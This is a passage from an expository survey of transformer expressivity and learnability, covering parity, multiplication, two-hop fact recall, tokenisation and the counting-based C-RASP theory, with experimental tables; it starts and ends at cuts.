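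These results refute the inference from "no algorithm solves every case" to "language models can't solve the hard cases that matter to us". They are consistent with undecidability, because each conjecture turned out to have a proof that a model could find, and the models didn't have to settle every other statement in mathematics. They are also consistent with the sound part of Sikka and Sikka's argument, because the models could do far more computation than a short answer allows, as Claude did with its 14 million tokens on 3-SAT.

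They also show why checking matters. Mathematicians and machines took more than a century and a half to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can verify a formal proof one step at a time. Without a checker, a reader could not easily tell a correct proof from a convincing false one. Kambhampati recommends a similar division of labour, in which a model proposes and a reliable program checks. It is harder to say how often models fail at such problems, because a list of published proofs leaves out the unsuccessful attempts.

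## Why do transformers fail at tasks they could in principle perform?

Researchers have used bounds to explain why transformers struggle to compute parity, multiply numbers and combine two remembered facts. In each case, researchers later produced transformers that do the task, at least in part, without writing out intermediate steps. Many of the failures must therefore have a cause other than limited expressivity, and most of the evidence points to training.

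### Parity by hand and by training

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention computes PARITY at every input length. (The same paper, which a journal published in 2020, contains the result about nested brackets.) A hard-attention head looks only at the position with the highest score, so a few well-chosen bits can capture it:

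1. Fix a small share of the input bits at values that attract high scores from the first layer's heads. Each head can now depend on only a limited number of the remaining bits, because a fixed bit outscores all the others.
2. Do the same for each later layer, leaving 90% of the bits free overall. The output now depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with the input.
3. If more than c bits are free, at least one of them has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

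With one head per layer, the formulas in Hahn's proof make the constant c at least a billion for two layers. For three layers, c has more than 600 million digits. The proof therefore doesn't explain failures on strings of fifty bits.

Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. A head averages over n positions, and if its scores stay bounded, each position gets a weight of about 1/n. Flipping one input bit then changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. The network could still be right every time, but its confidence would approach 50% as the strings got longer.

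Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a softmax transformer can indeed be right every time. They chose the weights by hand for a network with two layers and two heads. If k of the n tokens are ones, it works like this:

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to every position, which gives k/n.
2. At each position i, the feed-forward network compares i with k. It outputs 1/n if they are equal and 0 otherwise, so it marks only position k.
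3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The difference between them is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

The network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but with very little confidence. When n is even, the final number is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the attention heads focus on their target positions. For n = 100 and c = 1, this is ±0.00015, so the network gives the right answer a probability of 50.004%. Layer normalisation can raise this confidence to any desired level, but only if it omits the small constant that real models add to avoid dividing by zero.

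Chiang and Cholak then trained networks of the same shape, with the same position encodings, but none learned PARITY under any settings they tried. Their hand-built solution suggests why. One of its weights carries the count of ones and has to equal 1. If a string contains 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004, it marks position 502 and gives the right answer again. As the weight changes, the error rises and falls so quickly that its slope provides almost no information during training about where the solution is.

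The small influence of single symbols did cause a different failure. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string. Networks trained on short strings did badly on strings of 1,000 symbols, because the extra positions drew attention away from the first bit. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, solved the problem. When transformers were trained to translate short English sentences into Vietnamese and tested on long ones, the same change raised their score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

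### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is fragile, no matter how its weights are found. Their explanation uses average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n.

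For PARITY, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n, the length of the input. For MAJORITY, most flips make no difference. With 101 bits, a flip can change the answer only if the string has 50 or 51 ones. About 16% of strings have that many, and in each of them, 51 bits are decisive. The average sensitivity is therefore about 0.16 × 51, or 8.

| Function | Average sensitivity | With 101 bits | Minimum sharpness on very long strings |
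|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | About √(2n/π) | 8 | 0 |
| PARITY | n | 101 | About 1 |

The last column measures how much a solution worsens when its weights are slightly off. Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. They write the two answers as 1 and −1 and prove that, on long strings, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that is tiny when the network's vectors are long. A sharpness of 1 is the same average squared change as replacing every answer with 0, halfway between yes and no. For PARITY, even a very small change to the weights changes the output this much if the strings are long enough.

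The reason is that attention computes averages. Changing one of n bits moves an average by about 1/n, so a network that reacts to every bit has to magnify small differences. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its components. If the components are almost equal, the division magnifies their differences. But a small random change to the weights makes the components less equal, so layer normalisation magnifies the differences much less and the network stops reacting to single bits.

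Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. This works well when many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one. For PARITY on long strings, the error barely changes until the weights are very close to a solution, so there is little to guide training toward it. Because the solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights, length generalisation suffers too. A network that is very slightly off can be perfect on the lengths it was trained on and still fail on much longer ones.

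Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length and function. In the successful runs, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and the function that returns the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the successful runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on part of the table of a random function of ten bits. The networks learned a function that was less sensitive than the real one.

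When a model writes out the parity so far after each bit, every step depends on only two bits. Sharpness then stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) uses this result to explain why written steps help with PARITY even though the task is in TC0. The link between sensitivity and sharpness may also hold more widely. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites research that found lower sensitivity was associated with flatter solutions and greater robustness for functions with more than two possible answers.

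Hahn and Rofin's theorem has limits. It gives no string length at which learning becomes difficult, and it covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input. It also describes the solutions but not how training reaches them. High sensitivity makes a solution hard to find but not impossible, since some of their runs learned PARITY at 30 bits, and extra training targets were enough for Li and colleagues' networks to learn modular addition, a close relative of parity that is just as sensitive.

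The evidence for a training problem is nevertheless strong. Weights that compute PARITY exist, and recurrent networks learn the task easily from similar data.

### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on three kinds of multi-step problem: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. With four-digit numbers this fell to 4%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

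To rule out a lack of practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Each number had up to four digits, and the product of the two digit counts was at most nine. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions had the same result. Dziri and colleagues also kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving, spending $50,000 on plain answers and $40,000 on worked solutions, but GPT-3 did no better on larger problems.

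Many wrong answers were partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so the models could learn these as shortcuts, and did. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a problem to pieces they saw in training instead of learning a general method, and that errors build up over many steps. They suspected that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks.

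### The circuit-evaluation argument

Peng and colleagues offered an explanation based on complexity theory. You can write multiplication as a circuit whose gates work on single digits. The circuit bound implies that a transformer cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits in a single pass unless TC0 = P. Peng and colleagues wrote that their theorem "goes a long way towards explaining" the results in *Faith and Fate*.

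This argument uses a reduction in the wrong direction. Writing multiplication as a circuit shows that anything that can evaluate every circuit can multiply, so multiplication is no harder than circuit evaluation. To show that multiplication is as hard, you would have to turn every circuit into a multiplication problem. Any polynomial-time task can be written as a circuit, including checking whether a number is even, so the same argument would show that transformers cannot tell odd numbers from even.

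Multiplication is in TC0. A shallow circuit can multiply all the pairs of digits at once and then use threshold gates to add the results. If multiplication were as hard as circuit evaluation, TC0 would equal P. Peng and colleagues say that their complexity results apply only when a task's depth is greater than log N, where N is the length of the prompt. A transformer doesn't have to use the usual method of long multiplication, which may be deeper than log N.

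The sum problem is also easier than circuit evaluation. You can split the list into short segments and find each segment's best sum for every combination of taking or leaving its first and last numbers. You can then combine neighbouring segments in pairs, as with the moves of the five cups, and finish in about log n rounds.

*Faith and Fate* itself contains evidence that no theoretical bound prevents transformers from multiplying numbers of these sizes. The fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied three-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps, so its architecture can handle the task that GPT-4 got wrong 41% of the time. It failed to generalise to longer numbers, but that doesn't show that a network trained on those longer numbers would fail too.

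### A small transformer that multiplies

Transformers can also fail on problems of the same size as those they were trained on. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training, it got less than 1% of products completely right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

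The small network reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 multiplication test problems when Bai and colleagues changed only how they trained it. In their method, called implicit chain of thought, each training example at first included the intermediate calculations. After every round of training, they removed the next eight tokens of these calculations, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished network multiplied without writing out any intermediate steps. Since its architecture was the same, a lack of expressivity cannot explain the earlier failure.

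To see what the network had learned, take 12 × 34 and work from the right:

1. *Ones.* 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8.
2. *Tens.* 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. *Hundreds.* 1 × 3, plus the carried 1, makes 4. Write 4.

In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on a running total, which is the sum of the products for its column and the carry from the column before. In the network that learned to multiply, heads in the first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions. Heads in the second layer then collected the products they needed. Bai and colleagues could read the running totals from this network's internal vectors with a linear formula. The same formula worked much less well on the network that failed.

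The failed network first learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. Those digits depend on many products at once, so getting only some of the products right may improve the network's predictions very little. Parity is an extreme case, since knowing all the bits but one gives you no information about the answer. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum, a setting of its weights that no small change improves.

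Bai and colleagues then tested this explanation by adding a second objective to ordinary training. The network also had to predict the running total for each digit from the output of two attention heads. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing a worked solution, which is good evidence that the training method was what had limited it. However, the fix is specific to multiplication, because someone has to know which intermediate values the network should predict. Bai and colleagues also cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so their finding that a larger network doesn't help may hold only for fairly small networks.

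The layout of the numbers may make training harder than necessary. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits that interact are far apart only because models receive them in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, as in school arithmetic, each step uses only neighbouring cells. A network that repeats a local rule on such a grid needs 321 parameters to multiply.

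Newer language models can multiply much larger numbers by writing out the intermediate steps. In early 2025 Yuntian Deng, one of Bai's co-authors, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did much better than its predecessor o1 and began to struggle only when multiplying numbers larger than 13 by 13 digits. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools, such as a program that does the calculation.

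### Combining two remembered facts

A model may have stored in its weights that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was Lennon's wife, yet fail to answer immediately when asked for the wife of the performer of "Imagine". The composition theorem does not cover this failure, although it predicts a similar one, because it applies to facts listed in the prompt and places no limit on what the feed-forward networks can store.

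Depth matters because a model answering in a single pass has to identify Lennon in one layer and look up his wife in a later one. If it stores the second fact only in earlier layers, it identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that this alone would not explain a complete failure, because if models stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order.

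Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", so that models could not have memorised the answers. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained a question combining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?". They then tested the models on the equivalent questions for the other 243.

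| How the model learned the two facts | Can it combine them without written steps? |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate fine-tuning documents | No, accuracy is at chance |
| Both invented, in the same fine-tuning document | Yes |
| Both invented, given together in the prompt | Yes |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | Often |

The models combined some pairs of facts but not others, so the architecture doesn't prevent two-step recall in general. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. When they wrote out the steps, the models also did well on the invented facts they could not otherwise combine.

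Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the failure by controlling where Llama stored the facts. They trained only the early layers on the first facts and only the later layers on the second, but accuracy without written steps stayed close to chance. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the middle person, such as Hay, didn't work either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a pattern that may explain these results. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. They then tested it on new combinations:

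| First fact used in two-step training questions | Second fact used in two-step training questions | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned |
| No | Yes | Learned later in training |
| Yes | No | Failed |
| No | No | Failed |

Only the second fact affected whether the network could answer a two-step question. The network identified the middle item by layer 5, then used the later layers to look up the second fact. But when it learned a fact in isolation, the early layers found the answer and the later layers passed it on, so the later layers never learned to look up that fact. The early layers could look it up, but they had already run by the time the network identified the middle item.

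To test this, Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the network twice. On the second run, the layers that stored the second fact received the middle item as input. The network could now answer all four kinds of question. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, also improved the network's answers in the two failing cases, even though the training included no new two-step questions.

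In Balesni and colleagues' test, the invented second facts had never been part of a two-step question, so Zhang and colleagues' result predicts the failure. It may also explain why models can use natural facts in such questions. Pretraining texts mention Python's creator in many contexts, and in some of these a model probably has to work out that the language is Python before looking up its creator. The attempt to store facts in the right layers shows that their location is not enough, because the later layers must also be able to use the middle item in the form the earlier layers produce.

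The amount of training data matters too. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained small models to combine two, three or four facts in a single pass. The models succeeded, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, while the number of layers grew only linearly. Starting with shorter chains reduced the data needed but didn't change this pattern. Two-step reasoning about facts in the prompt can also appear suddenly during training. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that included irrelevant facts. The model guessed among the possible answers for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

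Large models have become better at combining real-world facts without writing out intermediate steps. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, published in January 2026. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in training data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, while the older GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right. In December 2025 Greenblatt had found that recent models also did better at mathematics without written steps if the prompt repeated the problem or added filler tokens.

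These scores are far above chance but far below the models' accuracy when they write out the steps. The same model succeeds on one pair of facts and fails on another that needs just as many steps. Differences in training data explain this more easily than a bound on two-step recall does.

### Counting letters

In 2024 many people noticed that language models said there were two r's in "strawberry". Counting is in TC0 and the word has only ten letters, so none of the bounds is relevant. Before the network runs, a program called a tokeniser replaces the text with tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", or treats it as one token if there is a space before it. The network receives an arbitrary number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's.

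This cause lies outside expressivity and learnability as theorists usually study them. Their theorems about counting assume that the network receives the symbols it has to count. A language model asked to count letters receives tokens instead, so it has to remember how each token is spelled and then add up the letters. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, and a table of their spellings would easily fit in its weights. But the model has to learn the spellings from its training data, and people rarely spell out common words. If no training text gave any clue to a token's spelling, neither extra layers nor a better training method could supply it.

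You can test whether tokenisation caused a counting error by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. The counting problem stays the same, so an improvement suggests that it did. Xiang Zhang, Juntai Cao and Chenyu You ran experiments of this kind in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the tokeniser divided the string. A model can also separate the letters itself by spelling out the word before it counts, if it knows the spelling.

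Tokenisation may also have contributed to the multiplication errors in *Faith and Fate*, because the tokenisers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 combine several digits into one token. It cannot explain the failure of Bai and colleagues' network, which received every digit separately.

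## How well do the theories predict which tasks transformers solve?

Parity, multiplication and two-step recall became famous because transformers fail at them. A fairer way to test a theory is to write down what it predicts for many tasks, including some that transformers can do, and then train networks on all of them.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test whether the hierarchy predicts which tasks neural networks solve. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages need a stack, where the machine can see only the top item, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that it can read and write anywhere. Each network trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and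 passed a task if it reached 90% accuracy on inputs of 41 to 500.

The Chomsky hierarchy predicted the results for recurrent networks fairly well. A plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks and no others. A network with a stack also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and one with a tape solved four of the seven context-sensitive tasks as well.

Transformers' results did not fit the Chomsky hierarchy. They passed one task from the bottom level, the regular languages, which only requires comparing the first and last symbols, and one from the top level, sorting. They failed every other task, including parity, which is also regular. The hierarchy is based on machines that read one symbol at a time, while attention averages over the whole input. Averaging makes counting easy, and sorting a list of a few different symbols only requires counting each one.

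Delétang and colleagues suspected that many of the failures came from position encodings, which also caused failures in Yao and colleagues' experiments on long strings of brackets.

### Programs that count

In 2024 Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, a theory designed for transformers that takes the form of a small programming language. At each position in the input, a program stores true-or-false values and whole numbers. It can test which symbol is there, apply AND and NOT, and add, subtract or compare numbers. It can also count how many positions so far meet a condition. Information moves between positions only through these counts, which a transformer can compute with an attention head that attends equally to every position so far.

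For example, this program checks whether brackets of one type match:

1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position as bad if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. At the end, accept the string if it has no bad positions and the two counts are equal.

No C-RASP program can compute parity or decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. A machine with two states can do the second task, but C-RASP relies on counts, which don't show which letter came last. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) connects this limitation with transformers' persistent mistakes on such tasks.

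*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens and picks one that is almost as simple as possible, using a score that includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of up to n tokens.

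In the proof, the program provides a solution whose score stays the same however large n gets, so the learner never has to choose a much more complicated one. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

If the network has position encodings, the program may also look a fixed number of positions back or use a repeating pattern of positions.

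Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, training transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and testing them on lengths from 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 and failed on the four. The transformers also learned to copy longer strings, but only if no symbol appeared twice. Without repeats, a network can find the symbol it has just copied and output the next one. Copying arbitrary strings of n symbols requires about n bits to pass from the original to the copy, while a C-RASP program can pass only about log n. All these tasks are in TC0, so the circuit bound could not have distinguished the successes from the failures.

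In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a method for deciding whether any regular language has a C-RASP program. They trained transformers on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols for languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after 50 for the others.

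The theory can distinguish tasks that look almost identical. A program can recognize strings built from the pieces "ab" and "bbaa", but no program can recognize strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The difference shows up in a running total that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. In the first language, whenever the total falls below zero, it goes to −2 exactly once before it returns. A program can therefore tell whether the total is heading down to −2 or back to zero by comparing how often it has stepped down to −1 and to −2. In the second language, the total sometimes rises to 2 and sometimes only to 1, so counts over the whole string don't show what has happened since the total was last zero.

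For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, and they tried up to 1,000 random starts. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes, because the networks failed even with the best settings.

The theory does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate this length for every C-RASP program, and reports that in experiments accuracy always falls eventually. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive theory of length generalisation known, but points out that leaving this length unspecified leads to paradoxes. One example is the task of computing parity for strings of up to a million bits and answering "no" for anything longer. Only finitely many strings get a "yes",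 and every finite set of strings has a C-RASP program, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise on this task, although they may first have to train on strings of about a million bits.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories, using three tests:

- *Training size.* A transformer with four layers trained on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and then had to solve new inputs of the same size.
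- *Longer inputs.* Transformers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and had to succeed at every size up to 256. Altabaa and colleagues tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding position.
- *Language models.* Five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions of sizes up to 128 with reasoning switched off.

A task counted as solved if the best run or model scored at least 90% at the largest size. For most tasks, a score of zero means matching the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so a yes-or-no task usually requires 95% correct answers to count as solved.

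| Task | Training size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Majority | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Parity | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Report the symbol at a given position | Solved | – | Failed |
| Combine the bits at two or three given positions (2 tasks) | Failed | – | Failed |
| Combine the bits at two or three hidden, fixed positions (2 tasks) | Solved | Solved | – |
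| Add two binary numbers | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Brackets nested at most four deep, with one or two types (2 tasks) | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Brackets nested to any depth, one type | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| Brackets nested to any depth, two types | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1-hop induction: find the last symbol's previous occurrence and report what followed it | Solved | Solved | Failed |
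| The same with two or three hops (2 tasks) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Is a given link in a list of links? | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Does a path connect two points, with one-way or two-way links? (2 tasks) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The next table shows how many of these outcomes each theory predicted. The last row is a rule that always predicts failure.

| Theory | Predicts success if | Failures predicted | Training size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
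|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | A counting program solves the task | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | A finite-state machine that never counts in cycles solves it | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Shallow circuits without counting gates solve it | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | A short summary and a few looked-up tokens carry enough information past any cut in the input | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Shallow circuits with counting gates solve it | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
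| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Many computers with small memories solve it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | Few single-bit changes affect the answer, on average | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always failure | Never | 19 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

TC0 and MPC do worse than the rule on all three tests, and no theory beats the rule on language models. Among the six theories that cover every task, those that predict more failures do better at the training size and on language models.

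For small networks, C-RASP correctly predicted the outcomes of 16 of the 19 tasks. Assigning its 12 predicted failures to tasks at random would match about 10 outcomes on average, so its score isn't only a result of predicting failure often. For language models, C-RASP matched 12 of 17 outcomes, close to the 11 or so expected from random assignment. The tasks are not a random sample, because Altabaa and colleagues chose many of them so that the theories' predictions would differ.

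Sensitivity applies only to tasks on strings of bits, and among these it predicts failure only for parity. It beats the rule on these tasks by 6 to 4 at the training size and 5 to 2 on longer inputs.

### Wrong predictions

None of the wrong predictions refutes a theorem. Altabaa and colleagues treated membership of a class as a prediction of success, but the TC0 theorem only rules out tasks outside TC0. All nine of TC0's wrong predictions at the training size were for tasks that the theorem permits but the networks failed to learn.

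Star-free, AC0 and BAPO predict failure on majority because they assume hard attention, which these networks did not use. C-RASP allows averaging and correctly predicts success on majority, but it is the only theory that predicts failure on 1-hop induction. Small transformers learned that task, and 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and position encoding generalised to inputs of size 256.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the fact that C-RASP's counts can't depend on a later question, and they prove that this restriction can force a program to use many counts. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 keys, each with a yes or a no, and then asks about one of them. A softmax head can compare the question with every key, using vectors of only 12 numbers. A C-RASP program must count before it reads the question. Its counts must distinguish 2^1,024 possible lists, and each count has only 1,025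 possible values, so the program needs at least 103 counts.

The 1-hop result is weaker evidence of this limitation than it looks. The test strings were random and used only four symbols, so about 97% of the time the last symbol had already appeared within the previous ten positions. A network that used only those ten positions would therefore have passed. A C-RASP program can do the same if it can access positions a fixed distance back, as Huang and colleagues allow for networks with position encodings. The impossibility proof applies to strings where the last symbol's previous occurrence can be arbitrarily far away.

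Binary addition is in AC0, yet the networks could add only short numbers. More data helped, and results varied widely between runs, which suggests a problem with training. The networks were also tested on a different task from the one the theorists analysed, which was checking a proposed sum. They had to write the sum out, and at the largest size an answer counted only if all 257 bits were right.

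The bracket tasks were just as strict. At each point in a string, the network had to list every symbol that could come next, and one mistake made the whole string count as wrong. A string with 256 pairs of brackets requires 513 predictions, so a network could pass only if it made fewer than about one mistake in 5,000 predictions. This strictness may partly explain why C-RASP wrongly predicted success on longer strings of shallow brackets.

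Checking whether a link is in a list only requires looking it up, but the small networks failed even at this. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and trained the network to say, for each link, whether it was the right one. With these changes, the network solved every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. The architecture can therefore do the task, but because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

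One apparent failure depended on how many networks the researchers tried. When tested on strings of the same length as those in training, the networks did not learn to match one type of bracket, nested to any depth, in strings of more than 64 pairs. But in the test on longer inputs, a network trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded at 256. The first test used a single design, while the second tried 27 designs with five random starts each, and only one of these 135 networks succeeded. That network had no position encodings, which suits the counting program for matching brackets.

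### Right for the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predict that transformers fail on parity, supposedly because no single set of weights works for all lengths. But the networks failed even on strings of eight bits. The largest training set had 65,536 examples, an average of 256 for each of the 256 possible strings. Accuracy on the training examples was still only 49.7% to 59.1%. Expressivity was not the problem, since a lookup table with 256 rows would have solved the task at this length.

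All six theories that apply to the path-finding tasks predict failure, and the networks failed even with eight points. The same networks failed to learn to tell whether a single link was in the list. A network that can't look up one link is unlikely to follow a path of several, so we don't need a bound to explain the failure.

For induction with two or three hops, C-RASP gets credit for predictions that its proof doesn't cover. The proof requires at least five symbols for two hops and six for three, but the test used only four.

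Language models failed on majority at size 128, as AC0 predicts, but small transformers with softmax attention learned it. The language models therefore probably didn't fail for the reason AC0 gives, which is that heads can't average. The language models also failed to report the symbol at a given position, which the small transformers learned to do. The input format may have made this harder for the language models, because they had to find, say, the 87th symbol in a written list, while the small transformers received each position as a single token.

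When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions with medium reasoning effort, it solved most of them up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and deciding whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. They suspect that the unusual answer format caused the bracket failures. GPT-5 ran out of tokens on some of the addition questions, but leaving those out would not have changed the result. The seven theories concern only a single pass, so they make no predictions about this test. Reasoning gives a model more sequential steps and also lets it use methods it has practised in writing, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

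## How can one test whether a bound causes a failure?

To show that a bound causes a failure, you have to rule out other possible causes. The table lists six checks and the results that would count for or against the bound being the cause.

| Step | Counts for the bound | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the threshold size | Failures begin at or above it | Failures occur far below it |
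| 2. Change only the resource that the bound names | The failure point moves at the predicted rate | The failure point stays where it was |
| 3. Try a matched task just inside the class | The model solves the matched task | The model fails it in the same way |
| 4. Build a solution by hand, or optimise directly on the test cases | Neither method works | Either method works |
| 5. Check the fit to the training data | The model fits inputs below the threshold but not above it | The model can't fit even small inputs, or fits its training data and fails on new inputs of the same size |
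| 6. Change the tokens, data and supervision | The failure point stays where it was | The failure disappears or moves |

Step 4 can give the most decisive result, but only by ruling the bound out. If any network with the same dimensions solves all the cases the bound covers, the bound can't explain the failure. Such a network may exist even if nobody finds it.

### When the bound has no threshold

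Communication bounds give a formula for the threshold size, such as the one that yielded about 14,350 items for a layer of GPT-3. Circuit bounds don't, but you can often rule them out as the cause of failures below a certain size by finding a construction that solves the task up to that size.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a hand-built network for tracking permutations. The network combines moves in pairs. It needs four layers for each doubling of the list's length, plus five layers for the remaining work.

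| Layers | Moves the hand-built network can track |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 |
| 80 | 262,144 |
| 96 | about 4.2 million |

(The paper's introduction gives 107 moves for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, because it doesn't round the number of doublings down to a whole number.) The construction uses idealised averaging attention, so the model it describes is similar but not identical to a real one. Even so, if an 80-layer model loses track of five cups after twenty swaps, the circuit bound is not a good explanation.

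A construction can depend on resources that are easy to overlook. The same paper shows that 32 layers can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of up to 128 points. But that design needs n³ filler tokens for n points, or about two million for 128 points, so it is weak evidence about what a model can do with an ordinary prompt.

### Adding layers or adding width

Merrill and Sabharwal also ran the experiment described in step 2. They trained transformers to track five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. This restricted task is still NC1-complete.

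After every move, the network had to report the rearrangement so far. One series of networks had 6 to 24 layers and vectors of length 512. The other had 6 layers and vectors of length 128 to 1,024. For each size, Merrill and Sabharwal took the best of several runs and recorded the longest list on which its accuracy was at least 95%. The table shows values from the lines they fitted to these results.

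| Layers, at width 512 | Moves solved | Width, with 6 layers | Moves solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
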